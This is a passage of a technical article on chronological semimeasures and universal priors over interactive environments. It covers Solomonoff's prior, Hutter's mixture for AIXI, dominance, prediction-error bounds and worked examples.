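# Chronological semimeasures and universal priors over interactive environments

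## Predicting a sequence and predicting an environment that responds to actions

A universal prior assigns some probability to every computable explanation of the data. Ray Solomonoff devised the first one in the early 1960s for sequence prediction, the task of guessing the next symbol of a string from the symbols before it. A sequence predictor only observes, whereas a chess program or a robot also acts, and its actions partly determine what it observes next. Researchers use functions called chronological semimeasures to extend Solomonoff's prior to environments that respond to actions. The best-known use of these functions is in AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI predicts with a universal prior over environments and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly, and theorists treat it as an ideal against which to compare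 other agents.

### Solomonoff's prior

Hay (2007), in *Universal Semimeasures*, introduces the idea with a computer running an unknown program. Someone who knows nothing about the program has to treat each of its bits as equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a particular program of n bits has probability 2^(−n). The probability that the computer prints a given sequence is the sum of the probabilities of all the programs that print it. Sequences with a pattern get relatively high probability because programs shorter than the sequences can generate them.

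The exact definition needs a reference machine U. This is a universal Turing machine that reads its program from a one-way input tape and writes to a one-way output tape, so that it can never take back a symbol. With l(p) for the length of a program p, Solomonoff's prior is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)),

where the sum runs over the minimal programs p that make U print a string beginning with x. (Minimal means that no shorter beginning of p already has this effect.) M(x) is thus the chance that the output of U begins with x when fair coin flips supply the program.

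Some programs print x and then either halt or run forever without printing anything more. Their weight counts towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x).

This makes M a semimeasure and not a probability measure. A semimeasure is a function ν from finite strings to nonnegative numbers that gives the empty string at most 1 and satisfies, for every string x,

ν(x) ≥ Σ ν(xb),

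where b runs over the symbols of the alphabet. If both conditions hold with equality throughout, ν is a measure. Suppose that ν(x) = 0.50, ν(x0) = 0.30 and ν(x1) = 0.15. The missing probability at x is then 0.05. Hay proves that semimeasures correspond to ordinary probability measures over the set of finite and infinite sequences, which makes 0.05 the probability that the sequence stops after x. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets beside this another reading, on which the 0.05 is a defect of the predictor. Leaving the offending programs out of the sum would avoid the issue, but no algorithm can determine which programs compute true measures.

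M is not computable, but it is lower semicomputable, which means that an algorithm can produce an increasing sequence of numbers that converges to M(x) without indicating how close it has come. One such algorithm runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−l(p)) to a running total whenever it finds a new minimal program p whose output begins with x. The total is always a lower bound on M(x), and it may still grow because a program that has printed nothing for a million steps may yet print the next symbol.

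A second definition of M starts from hypotheses instead of programs. The prefix complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and halts, on a machine where no valid program is the beginning of another. A string of a million zeros has a small K, while a record of a million coin tosses will almost certainly have a K of about a million bits. For a lower semicomputable semimeasure ν, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that approximates ν from below. Since no program begins another, the numbers 2^(−K(ν)) add up to at most 1 and can serve as prior weights:

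M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x),

where the sum now runs over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν. The mixture and the program sum agree up to a constant factor, and this report's subject rarely needs more than that.

 
*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves a closer match: over all choices of machine and weights, the two definitions yield the same class of priors.

### Dominance and the bound on prediction error

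Nearly everything that theorists prove about M rests on one inequality. For every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν and every string x,

M(x) ≥ c · 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x),

where the constant c > 0 depends only on the reference machine. The mixture form makes the proof immediate, since every term of the sum is nonnegative and M(x) is at least as large as the single term for ν. In general, one semimeasure dominates another if it is at least a fixed positive constant times the other on every string. The important word is "fixed". However long x grows, M(x) never falls below ν(x) by more than the same factor.

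The probability M assigns to b following x is M(b|x) = M(xb)/M(x). Dividing by M(x0) + M(x1) instead normalizes the two predictions so that they sum to one. Hutter notes in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* that Solomonoff's error bound holds either way, but that M is no longer lower semicomputable once normalized.

The simplest case is an infinite binary sequence ω that a program of k bits computes. Let p_n be the probability that M gives to the bit ω_n after seeing the bits before it. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state the bound

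Σ (1 − p_n) ≤ k ln 2 + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a constant that does not depend on ω. The proof takes three steps. Each error 1 − p_n is at most ln(1/p_n). The sum of these logarithms is the logarithm of a product of fractions in which each denominator cancels against the next numerator, and what remains is at most ln(1/M(ω_1…ω_N)) for the first N bits. Dominance then caps this quantity at k ln 2 plus a constant, whatever N is. For a program of 100 bits the total error over the whole infinite sequence is about 69, plus the constant.

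*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a version that counts wrong guesses. When M favours the wrong bit, it gives the right bit probability at most one half, so the value of M on the observed string falls by at least half. By dominance, this can happen only about k times, so M makes at most about k mistakes.

Solomonoff's theorem of 1978 covers random sources. Let μ be a computable measure that generates the sequence, and let E denote the expectation under μ. Then

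Σ E[(M(0|x) − μ(0|x))²] ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ) + O(1),

where the sum runs over all time steps and x is the string seen before each step. The argument has the same shape as before. Half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, bounds the squared error at each step. The divergences of successive steps add up to the expected value of ln(μ(x)/M(x)) on the whole string, and dominance caps that at K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. Because the total is finite, the predictions of M converge to those of μ with probability one. Cumulative squared error is still a standard yardstick: *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adopts it as the main criterion for learned approximations of M.

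The bound has two weaknesses that carry over to every later construction. Its constant depends on the reference machine, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* points out that a sufficiently poor machine can make the bound arbitrarily large. The bound also limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Leike notes that on a computable sequence, M(ω_n|ω_1…ω_(n−1)) approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function, even though the sum of the errors is small.

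### The interaction cycle

In the interactive setting, the agent and environment take turns in cycles. In cycle t, the agent takes an action a_t and the environment returns a percept e_t, which usually consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the sequence a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 … of all actions and percepts so far. Hutter models the agent and environment as two Turing machines, each with a private work tape and an output tape that serves as the other's input tape.

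Two functions describe what happens. A policy π gives the probability π(a_t|h) of the next action after a history h. An environment ν gives the probability ν(e_t|h a_t) of the next percept after the history and the latest action. Multiplying the environment's factors over t cycles gives

ν(e_1…e_t || a_1…a_t) = ν(e_1|a_1) · ν(e_2|a_1 e_1 a_2) · … · ν(e_t|a_1 e_1 … a_t),

or ν(e||a) for short. The double bar separates the percepts, which have probabilities, from the actions, which the formula takes as given. No percept may depend on a later action, and this is the condition that the word "chronological" refers to.

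A box with two buttons and a lamp shows why the notation matters. Suppose the lamp lights with probability 0.9 after the left button and 0.2 after the right one. Then ν(on||left) = 0.9, ν(off||left) = 0.1, ν(on||right) = 0.2 and ν(off||right) = 0.8. These four numbers sum to 2, so they cannot be the probabilities of the four possible histories. Leike warns that an environment is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts. It becomes one only when combined with a policy. If the agent presses left with probability 0.7, the four histories have probabilities 0.63, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.24, which sum to 1.

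### What probability do the actions have?

Solomonoff's theory does not by itself cover interaction, even though a history is a string and M assigns a probability to every string. His bound assumes a computable source for the whole string, but in a history the environment generates only every other symbol. The definition of an environment does not specify how the remaining symbols, the actions, are generated.

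If the agent follows a computable policy π in a computable environment μ, the two together form a computable source, and Solomonoff's bound applies with a complexity of at most about K(μ) + K(π). The bound for learning a simple environment then includes the complexity of the agent. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show how large such an added term can be with an example from the related problem of learning to label inputs. A rule that separates black-and-white films from colour films should be easy to learn, but Solomonoff's bound depends on the complexity of the joint distribution over films and labels, and any realistic distribution over films is likely to be very complex.

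Even this weaker guarantee does not hold for some agents. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so the histories it produces do not come from any source in the class that M covers. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) therefore treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them and ask what a predictor can still learn about the percepts.

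There are two broad ways to extend Solomonoff's mixture to environments that respond to actions. The first assigns no probability to actions. It replaces the semimeasures in the mixture with lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures, which gives the chronological mixture ξ(e||a) that Hutter introduced for AIXI. The second assigns probabilities to actions as it does to any other symbol. It keeps a joint prior such as M over whole histories and takes the probability of each percept to be M(e_t|h a_t). The product of these conditional probabilities over all cycles is M_env(e||a). Wyeth and Hutter study this construction because it treats the agent's actions as events in the world, which might follow the same laws as the percepts.

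Sequence prediction and environment prediction can disagree even before the environment has responded. Suppose two explanations of the box each have prior weight one half. The left button lights the lamp with probability 0.9 under ν_1 and 0.2 under ν_2. The agent presses left. Environment prediction assigns no probability to actions, so the press leaves both weights at one half, and the predicted probability of light is 0.55. Suwandi (2026) shows in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* that this holds generally, because the policy contributes the same factor under every environment and so cancels from the weights. In sequence prediction, the explanations cover the agent as well. If a left press has probability 0.8 under ν_1 and 0.2 under ν_2, the press is evidence for ν_1, whose weight rises to 0.8, and the predicted probability of light becomes 0.76.

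The central question about prediction is whether such shifts do harm. The chronological mixture's dominance holds separately for every sequence of actions, while M's holds on whole histories. A history can be improbable just because its actions are, so M might predict a simple environment poorly when the actions are strange enough. A related question is whether a universal joint prior splits into one factor for the agent and one for the environment, as in the lamp example once the agent had a policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines policy-like semimeasures alongside environment-like ones, but M mixes explanations in which the agent and environment need not be independent.

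A chronological semimeasure can lose probability only at percepts, whereas a joint prior over actions and percepts can also lose it at actions. Because the agent's rewards lie in the future, its decisions depend on how the missing probability is interpreted.

A sequence predictor sees the right answer after every guess, but an agent sees only the consequence of the action it took. As Leike observes, it receives no evidence about what the other actions would have brought. An agent using either prior may therefore predict the results of the actions it takes well but those of the alternatives badly, and choosing well depends on predicting the alternatives too.

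M and ξ are both lower semicomputable, but an agent needs conditional probabilities, which are ratios of such numbers, and approximating the numerator and denominator from below does not approximate the ratio from below. An agent that uses these ratios to maximize expected reward may fall outside the class of programs its own prior covers. This matters for the chronological mixture once the environment contains other agents of the same kind, and for a joint prior even with one agent, because that agent's own actions are part of the string.

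## The chronological mixture, in which actions have no probabilities

The chronological mixture ξ has the same form as Solomonoff's mixture but sums over functions ν(e||a) that give probabilities only to percepts. Defining ξ therefore requires no assumption about how the actions arise. Hutter introduced it in 2000 and developed it in the 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Chernov, Shen and colleagues arrived at the same kind of function in *On-line probability, complexity and randomness* (2008), starting from a question about randomness that involves no agent.

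### A referee who tosses coins

Their example is a tournament in which a referee tosses a coin before each game to decide who starts. A hundred tails in a row would cast doubt on the referee's honesty, and so would tosses that always matched some simple function of the results of earlier games. A match with the results of later games would prove nothing, because starting may help a player to win. Similarly, a rule that predicts winning lottery numbers from the previous day's newspaper suggests fraud, but one that derives them from the next day's newspaper does not, because that newspaper may print them.

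An honest referee's coin toss lands heads with probability 1/2, whatever happened before it. So if someone uses a fixed rule to guess each of N tosses from the information available at the time, every guess should be right with probability 2^(−N). Ordinary probability theory can express this only with a distribution over everything else, including the games and the newspapers. Nobody has such a distribution, and the claim that the referee is honest does not depend on one.

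Chernov and colleagues instead use a tree whose levels alternate between outside information X_i, which arrives without probabilities, and bits b_i, which arrive with them. They define an on-line probability distribution as a function on the nodes of this tree that equals 1 at the root. Where a bit arrives, the values of the two child nodes add up to the value of their parent. Where outside information arrives, every child has the same value as its parent.

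If the outside information is the agent's action and the bit is the percept, the value at a node is ν(e||a). Chernov and colleagues interpret it as the probability of reaching the node for someone who wants to reach it and makes the right moves. With the two-button box, someone determined to press left gets the history "left, on" with probability 0.9.

An event such as "the lamp lights" depends on the button as well as the box, so a function of this kind gives it only an upper probability, which is the highest probability that any way of choosing the actions can achieve. The upper probability is 0.9 that the lamp lights, since one can press left, and 0.8 that it stays dark, since one can press right, for a total of 1.7.

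One computes an upper probability by working backwards through the tree. A complete history has value 1 if it belongs to the event and 0 otherwise. The value of a node is the weighted average of its branches' values if a percept comes next, and their maximum if an action comes next. AIXI evaluates future rewards the same way, alternating maxima and averages. If an event with a tiny upper probability occurs, that is a reason to doubt the referee, however the outside information arose.

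### The chronological condition

A chronological semimeasure is a nonnegative function ν that gives the empty history at most 1 and satisfies, for every history and every action a_t,

ν(e_1…e_(t−1) || a_1…a_(t−1)) ≥ Σ ν(e_1…e_t || a_1…a_t),

where the sum runs over the possible percepts e_t. Chernov and colleagues call it an on-line semimeasure and fix its value on the empty history at exactly 1. With equality throughout, it is a chronological measure.

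The action a_t appears on the right of the inequality but not on the left. Whichever action the agent takes, the total probability of the percepts that can follow is therefore bounded by an amount fixed before the action. In a chronological measure, the total always equals that amount. In a semimeasure it may be smaller, and Hutter notes that the sum on the right can then vary with a_t. For example, if an environment returns a percept after action 0 but hangs forever after action 1, the sum is 1 for action 0 and 0 for action 1, and both values satisfy the inequality.

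Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, express the condition using a family of semimeasures over percepts, one for each infinite sequence of actions. The family is chronological if the semimeasures for any two action sequences that agree up to cycle t give the same probabilities to the first t percepts.

Suppose the first percept always equals the second action, so that a percept depends on a later action. This rule is well defined for any fixed pair of actions. But the agent chooses its second action after seeing the first percept, and its policy may be to choose the opposite of what it saw. If the first percept is 1, the second action is 0, so the first percept should have been 0. No history is consistent with both the environment and this policy.

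The inequality excludes this environment. When the second action is 1, the first percept is certain to be 1, so ν(1||a_1) must be at least 1. When the second action is 0, the first percept is certain to be 0, so ν(0||a_1) must also be at least 1. Their sum is at least 2, but the condition for the first cycle allows at most 1. The inequality also excludes weaker dependence. If the first percept matches the second action with probability 0.75, the same argument gives a sum of at least 1.5.

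Legg explains in *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008) that the chronological condition prevents any such conflict, and that any policy combines with any chronological measure to form a probability distribution over histories.

### Why ν(e||a) is not a conditional probability

The quantity ν(e||a) differs from the probability of the percepts given the actions when the agent's later actions depend on earlier percepts, despite the similar notation.

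Suppose each percept is the toss of a fair coin. The agent's first action is 1, and from then on it repeats the last percept. Let P be the resulting distribution over whole histories. If the first two actions are both 1, the first percept must have been 1, because otherwise the second action would have been 0. So P(e_1 = 1 | a_1 = 1, a_2 = 1) is 1. The chronological probability of the same percept is only 1/2, since the coin is fair whatever the agent does afterwards. The second action is evidence about the first percept but did not influence it. ν(e||a) excludes such evidence because each of its factors conditions only on the history up to the current action.

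A chronological semimeasure is still compatible with many joint distributions. Wyeth and Hutter point out that one can choose any probabilities for the actions, such as equal ones, and multiply them into ν(e||a). The result is a semimeasure over whole histories, and multiplying its conditional probabilities at the percept positions gives back ν(e||a). This works for every choice, so ν(e||a) contains no information about the policy.

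The chronological condition is easy to break by accident. Hutter's 2005 book gives an alternative definition of the universal mixture, which Wyeth and Hutter interpret as an attempt to take the agent's intended actions into account in advance. They report that this alternative is not a chronological semimeasure, though they have not published the proof.

### Building the mixture

Forming ξ requires a list of all lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures. No algorithm can produce this list by going through all programs and discarding the unsuitable ones, because a program may run for an arbitrarily long time before its values violate the chronological semimeasure condition. Instead, the algorithm keeps every program and limits its values so that they satisfy the condition. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) uses a similar method to build a universal semimeasure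 without actions, and Hutter's construction adapts the method to interaction.

The construction of the mixture begins with a list of programs that approximate functions from below. Each program φ takes a history h and a stage number s, and returns a fraction φ(h,s) that never decreases as s grows. Hutter uses primitive recursive functions, whose programs always halt. An algorithm can list them all, and every lower semicomputable function is the limit of one of them.

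The trimming starts at the empty history and works outwards. The trimmed value of the empty history at stage s is the latest value of φ, up to that stage, that does not exceed 1. Now suppose that a history h already has a trimmed value at stage s. For each action a, one looks for the latest stage i, up to s, at which

Σ φ(hae,i) ≤ the trimmed value of h at stage s,

where the sum runs over the percepts e. The trimmed value of each history hae is then φ(hae,i), with the same i for every percept. Such a stage always exists because all values are zero at stage 0. (If there are infinitely many percepts, Hutter sets the values of all but finitely many to zero at each stage, which keeps the sum finite.)

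For example, suppose that the empty history has the trimmed value 1 and that there are two percepts. After some action, φ gives them 0.3 and 0.3 at stage 1, 0.5 and 0.4 at stage 2, and 0.7 and 0.6 at stage 3. The sums are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.3. The sum exceeds 1 at stage 3 and at every later stage, because the values never decrease. The trimmed values therefore stay at 0.5 and 0.4, and the remaining 0.1 of the probability is assigned to neither percept.

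The trimmed values satisfy the chronological condition at every stage. They also never decrease from one stage to the next, because later stages have more candidates for i and a larger limit on the sum. In the limit they form a lower semicomputable chronological semimeasure, whatever the starting program. The algorithm trims the percepts' values separately for each action and never adds values across different actions. Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators" in the proofs of universality and convergence.

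We must still check that trimming does not change a function that already satisfies the condition. This can fail if the values of two percepts reach their limits of 0.5 and 0.5 after finitely many stages, while the value of the history before them rises through 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 without ever reaching 1. The percepts' values would then sum to more than the history's value at every later stage, and the trimmed values would stay too low forever.

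Hutter avoids this by multiplying the approximation at stage s by 1 − 1/s, which keeps every positive value strictly below its limit. At any stage, the sum over percepts is then strictly less than the limiting value of the preceding history, so the trimmed value of that history eventually exceeds the sum. The trimming therefore eventually admits every stage of the approximation, and the trimmed function has the same limit as the original. Since the modified approximation also comes from a program on the list, the trimmed list contains every lower semicomputable chronological semimeasure and nothing else.

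Call the functions on this list ν_1, ν_2, ν_3 and so on, and give each a positive weight w_i so that the weights add up to at most 1. The chronological mixture is

ξ(e||a) = Σ w_i · ν_i(e||a).

The usual weights are 2^(−K(ν)), but Wyeth and Hutter also mention 1/(i(i+1)). Any positive weights will do if an algorithm can approximate them from below, and the choice changes ξ by at most a constant factor. This bound doesn't settle whether the change is harmless for an agent that has to choose actions. The mixture satisfies the chronological condition because each of its terms does, and it is lower semicomputable because its weights and terms are. It therefore belongs to the class it sums over.

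Dominance follows from the sum as it does for M. For every i, every sequence of percepts and every sequence of actions,

ξ(e||a) ≥ w_i · ν_i(e||a).

With the weights 1/(i(i+1)), the tenth environment has weight 1/110. ξ therefore gives the observed percepts at least 1/110 of the probability that ν_10 gives them, however long the interaction lasts and whatever actions the agent takes, including sequences that no computable policy would produce. Because the constant doesn't depend on the actions, error bounds for percepts are possible. Any other member of the class that dominates every environment in the class agrees with ξ up to a constant factor, since each dominates the other.

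*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* requires the conditional probability of each percept to be lower semicomputable, whereas Hutter requires this only of the product ν(e||a). Products of lower semicomputable factors are lower semicomputable, so Hutter's class contains all the environments of the stricter definition. It also contains others, such as the environment that ignores the actions and produces percepts with the probabilities of Solomonoff's prior M. The conditional probabilities of this environment are not lower semicomputable.

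### An example with three environments

A mixture of three environments, with single bits as actions and percepts, can be computed by hand. The copying environment has weight 1/2 and always returns the agent's last action as the percept. The constant environment has weight 1/4 and always returns 0. The coin environment has weight 1/4 and returns a fair coin toss.

Suppose the agent takes the actions 1 and then 0, and receives the percepts 1 and then 0. The copying environment gives these percepts probability 1, the constant environment gives them 0, and the coin environment gives them 1/4. The mixture therefore gives them

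ξ(1,0 || 1,0) = 1/2 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 + 1/4 · 1/4 = 9/16.

Calculating cycle by cycle gives the same number. After the action 1, the probability of the percept 1 is 1/2 from copying plus 1/8 from the coin, which makes 5/8. This percept rules out the constant environment and raises the weight of copying to 4/5, leaving 1/5 for the coin. After the action 0, the probability of the percept 0 is therefore 4/5 + 1/10 = 9/10. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 5/8 × 9/10 = 9/16.

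The weights are now 8/9 for copying and 1/9 for the coin. The agent's third action does not change these weights. If that action is 1, the next percept is 1 with probability 8/9 + 1/18 = 17/18.

The first cycle distinguished the copying environment from the constant one only because the action was 1. If the agent had played 0 and received 0, both environments would have predicted the percept perfectly, and their weights would have stayed in a two-to-one ratio. Only the coin environment's weight would have fallen, from 1/4 to 1/7.

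The following table gives the probabilities of all four pairs of percepts when the actions are 1 and then 0.

| Percepts | Copying | Constant | Coin | ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 5/16 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 9/16 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/16 |

The last column adds up to 1, as it would for any other pair of actions. (The full mixture adds up to less than 1, because it includes environments that sometimes return nothing.) There are four possible pairs of actions, so the values of ξ over all histories of two cycles add up to 4. After t cycles the total is 2^t.

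The excess arises at the actions. The history consisting of action 1 and percept 1 has the value 5/8. Extending it by either action, 0 or 1, leaves the value at 5/8, so the two extensions together have twice the value of the original history. In a semimeasure over whole histories, their total could not exceed the original value. Multiplying by action probabilities removes the excess. If the agent chooses each action by a fair coin toss, every two-cycle history has a quarter of its former value, and the total is 1.

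This example also illustrates dominance. If the percepts keep copying the actions, ξ gives the percepts a probability of at least 1/2 after any number of cycles, even if the actions follow no pattern.

### The mixture as a random program

Like Solomonoff's prior, ξ also has a definition in terms of programs. It uses a universal machine U that runs a program p and receives the agent's actions on a separate tape. The machine has to print the percept e_t before it can read the next action a_(t+1). Up to a constant factor,

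ξ(e_1…e_t || a_1…a_t) = Σ 2^(−l(p)),

where the sum runs over the minimal programs p that make U print e_1…e_t when it receives a_1…a_t. This is the probability that U responds to these actions with these percepts when fair coin flips supply the program. The coin flips do not supply the actions.

Each program is a deterministic environment, with a fixed response to every sequence of actions, unless it hangs. Deterministic environments are enough to model random ones because a program's code can contain random bits. For example, a program that prints the rest of its own code, one bit per cycle, behaves like a fair coin to someone who does not know the code.

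The program sum satisfies the chronological condition. Any program that prints e_1…e_t in response to a_1…a_t must already have printed e_1…e_(t−1) in response to a_1…a_(t−1). For a given action a_t, each program that printed e_1…e_(t−1) prints at most one next percept e_t, so the total weight of the programs that print any e_t is at most the total weight of the programs that printed e_1…e_(t−1). For a different a_t, the same programs are grouped differently by the percept they print. The program sum is also lower semicomputable, for the same reason as M. It is therefore one of the functions in the mixture, and ξ dominates it.

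For the two definitions to agree, the program sum must also dominate ξ. This requires a representation theorem: for every lower semicomputable chronological semimeasure ν, there is a machine T that, when its program consists of random bits, responds to the actions a with the percepts e with probability exactly ν(e||a). Hutter stated this theorem without proof in a 2000 paper. Chernov and colleagues proved it by assigning a part of the interval from 0 to 1 to every history.

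### Dividing an interval among histories

Suppose a random number α between 0 and 1 decides how the box with the lamp behaves. If the agent presses left, the lamp lights when α is below 0.9. If the agent presses right, it lights when α is below 0.2. With α = 0.5, the lamp would light after left and stay dark after right. The probabilities of light and dark are 0.9 and 0.1 after left, and 0.2 and 0.8 after right. These four numbers add up to 2 because each button divides the whole interval separately.

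The division is not unique. The lamp could instead light after the right button when α is above 0.8. The probabilities for each button would not change, but the chance that α makes the lamp respond to both buttons would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. The function ν(e||a) does not determine this chance, and no agent could measure it, because an agent can press only one button in the first cycle.

In general, each history h has a set S(h) made up of intervals between 0 and 1. The total length of S(h) must equal ν(e||a), where e and a are the percepts and actions in h. Adding an action to the history does not change the set. The percepts that can follow that action have non-overlapping subsets of S(h), but the subsets for different actions may overlap.

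Since an algorithm can only approximate ν from below, it has to build the sets gradually. It starts with empty sets and uses an approximation that satisfies the chronological condition at every stage, such as the one from Hutter's trimming. Whenever the approximate value of a history hae rises, the algorithm enlarges S(hae) by the same amount, using a part of S(h) not yet assigned to any percept after the action a. It updates shorter histories before longer ones. S(h) always has enough room because the condition keeps the values of hae, summed over the percepts e, at or below the value of h. The algorithm never removes any part of a set, and in the limit the length of each set equals the value that ν gives.

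*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses the same argument for semimeasures on single outputs, without interaction. There, all the probabilities together only need to fit into one interval. With actions, the algorithm has to repeat the division inside every set and for every action.

The machine T works as follows.

1. It treats its random bits as the binary digits of a number α and reads as many of them as it needs.
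2. It reads the first action a_1 and runs the algorithm until α turns out to lie in the set of some history a_1 e_1. It then prints e_1.
3. It reads the next action a_2 and looks for a percept e_2 such that α lies in the set of a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2. It prints e_2 and continues in the same way.

T can confirm from finitely many digits that α lies inside an interval, unless α is an endpoint, which has probability zero. If α lies in none of the sets that follow an action, T searches forever and prints nothing more. The probability of this is exactly the probability missing from ν at that point. Otherwise T prints each percept before it reads the next action, as the chronological condition requires. It responds to the actions a with the percepts e exactly when α lies in the set for that history, which has probability ν(e||a).

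A description of T needs only a program that approximates ν and the fixed procedure above, so its length is K(ν) plus a constant. The universal machine U can simulate T if its program is this description followed by the random bits for T. The probability that a random program begins with this description is 2^(−K(ν)), up to a constant factor. The program sum is therefore at least a constant times 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e||a), for every ν in the class. The mixture ξ is in the class, so the program sum dominates ξ. Since ξ also dominates the program sum, the two agree up to a constant factor.

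### The shortest interactive program

Solomonoff's prior gives a string high probability if a short program prints it. Similarly, ξ gives a percept sequence high probability, given the actions, if a short interactive program prints it. An interactive program reads a_1, prints e_1, reads a_2, prints e_2 and so on. Let k be the length of the shortest interactive program that prints the percept bits e in response to the actions a. Chernov and colleagues prove that −log₂ ξ(e||a) lies between k and k + 2 log k, up to an additive constant, so ξ(e||a) is roughly 2^(−k).

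An interactive program cannot use actions it has not yet received, which can make it much longer than a program given all the actions in advance. Suppose the actions are a million coin tosses and each percept happens to equal the next action. Given all the actions in advance, a very short program could print the percepts. An interactive program has to contain almost the whole sequence, so it is about a million bits long, and ξ gives the percepts a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). If each percept equals the current action instead, the shortest interactive program only has to copy its input, so its length does not depend on the number of cycles, even though the percepts are just as irregular.

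## What dominance guarantees about predicting percepts

To predict the next percept with ξ, one divides its value with that percept by its value without it:

ξ(e_t|h a_t) = ξ(e_1…e_t || a_1…a_t) / ξ(e_1…e_(t−1) || a_1…a_(t−1)),

where h is the history before cycle t. Dominance limits the total error of these predictions, much as it does for Solomonoff's prior. The bounds depend on the complexity of the environment but not on that of the agent.

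### Deterministic environments

Suppose that a program of k bits computes each percept from the history and the latest action. Let p_t be the probability that ξ gives to the percept that arrives in cycle t. Then every sequence of actions satisfies

Σ (1 − p_t) ≤ k ln 2 + O(1).

Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove this for classification, where a predictor receives inputs one at a time and guesses the label of each. The inputs correspond to actions and the labels to percepts. Their proof also works if a percept depends on the whole history.

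As in the proof for M, each error 1 − p_t is at most ln(1/p_t), so the total error over N cycles is at most the logarithm of the product of the fractions 1/p_t. Write ξ_t for the value of ξ after t complete cycles, and ξ_t′ for its value after the agent has also taken its next action. The product is

(ξ_0′/ξ_1) · (ξ_1′/ξ_2) · … · (ξ_(N−1)′/ξ_N).

ξ does not assign probabilities to actions, so an action leaves its value unchanged and ξ_t′ = ξ_t. Each denominator therefore cancels against the next numerator, leaving at most 1/ξ_N. The true environment gives the observed percepts probability 1 and has complexity at most k plus a constant. By dominance, ξ_N is at least c · 2^(−k) for some constant c > 0, which gives the bound.

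The proof makes no assumption about how the actions arise. Even an adversary who knew the program and could calculate ξ could not push the total error above the bound. In the earlier mixture of a copying, a constant and a coin environment, the copying environment has weight 1/2, so if it is the true one, the total error is at most ln 2, or about 0.69. When the agent starts with action 1, the errors are 3/8, 1/10, 1/18 and so on, and they add up to about 0.59. If it plays 0 for a thousand cycles first, the errors in those cycles add up to only 0.28, because the constant environment predicts the same percepts. The first 1 then adds an error of 1/3, so delaying it raises the total to about 0.61, which is still below the bound.

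As with M, ξ gives some wrong percept a higher probability than the right one at most k + O(1) times. The bound also covers any probability that ξ assigns to no percept, because p_t is not normalized and 1 − p_t therefore includes it.

In the earlier example of classifying films, the bound for ξ contains the complexity of the rule but not that of the films. For M, Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that the total error on the labels can be infinite even if every label is 0.

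### Random environments

Now let μ be a computable chronological measure, and let the agent follow some policy π. The error in cycle t is the sum of the squared differences over all possible percepts e:

d_t = Σ (μ(e|h a_t) − ξ(e|h a_t))².

Hutter proves that

E[d_1 + d_2 + …] ≤ K(μ) ln 2 + O(1),

where the expectation is over the histories that μ and π produce together. (Solomonoff's bound has an extra factor of ½ because it counts the error for only one of the two symbols.)

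The proof compares d_t with the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the same cycle,

r_t = Σ μ(e|h a_t) · ln(μ(e|h a_t) / ξ(e|h a_t)).

Suwandi gives a short proof that d_t is at most r_t when both sets of probabilities sum to one. Let s be the sum of the differences μ − ξ over the percepts for which μ is larger. The differences in the other direction also add up to s. When nonnegative numbers add up to s, their squares add up to at most s², so d_t is at most 2s². Pinsker's inequality, a standard result of information theory, implies that 2s² is at most r_t. If the predictions of ξ sum to less than one, one can treat the missing probability as an extra percept that never occurs under μ, which leaves r_t unchanged and can only increase d_t.

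The next step adds up the divergences. The expected value of r_t equals the expected value of ln(μ(e_t|h a_t)/ξ(e_t|h a_t)) for the percept that occurs. The sum of these logarithms over N cycles is the logarithm of a product, which the same cancellation as before reduces to

ln(μ(e||a) / ξ(e||a)).

Dominance bounds this by K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant on every history, so its average over histories has the same bound under any policy.

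The policy's factors are the same under μ and under ξ, so they cancel in the ratio, which is why Hutter calls the actions spectators. In the example of the box with two buttons, the probability of light after a left press was 0.9 under the explanation ν_1 and 0.55 under the mixture of both explanations. If the agent presses left with probability 0.7, the history "left, on" has probability 0.63 under ν_1 and 0.385 under the mixture. The ratio is about 1.64, the same as 0.9/0.55. According to Hutter, the main difficulty in extending Solomonoff's proof was going from two symbols to a larger alphabet of percepts.

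The expected total error is finite, so with probability one the total is finite and d_t converges to zero. The same holds for the next two percepts, or any other fixed number, because their joint probability is a product of single predictions. The bound also limits how often ξ's predictions can have large errors. If the predicted probability of some percept is off by more than 0.1, d_t is more than 0.01. For an environment with K(μ) = 100, the expected number of such cycles is therefore at most about 6,900 plus a hundred times the unknown constant.

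In Suwandi's version of the bound, the expected total is at most ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the true environment, so there is no unknown constant when the mixture's weights are known. If the true environment is the coin, which has weight 1/4 in the mixture of three environments, the limit is about 1.39. For an agent that always plays 0, the expected total is about 0.69.

### What the actions may depend on

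In a deterministic environment, the actions may depend on anything. In a random one, the proof requires only that the next percept e_t still has probability μ(e_t|h a_t) given the history h and the latest action a_t.

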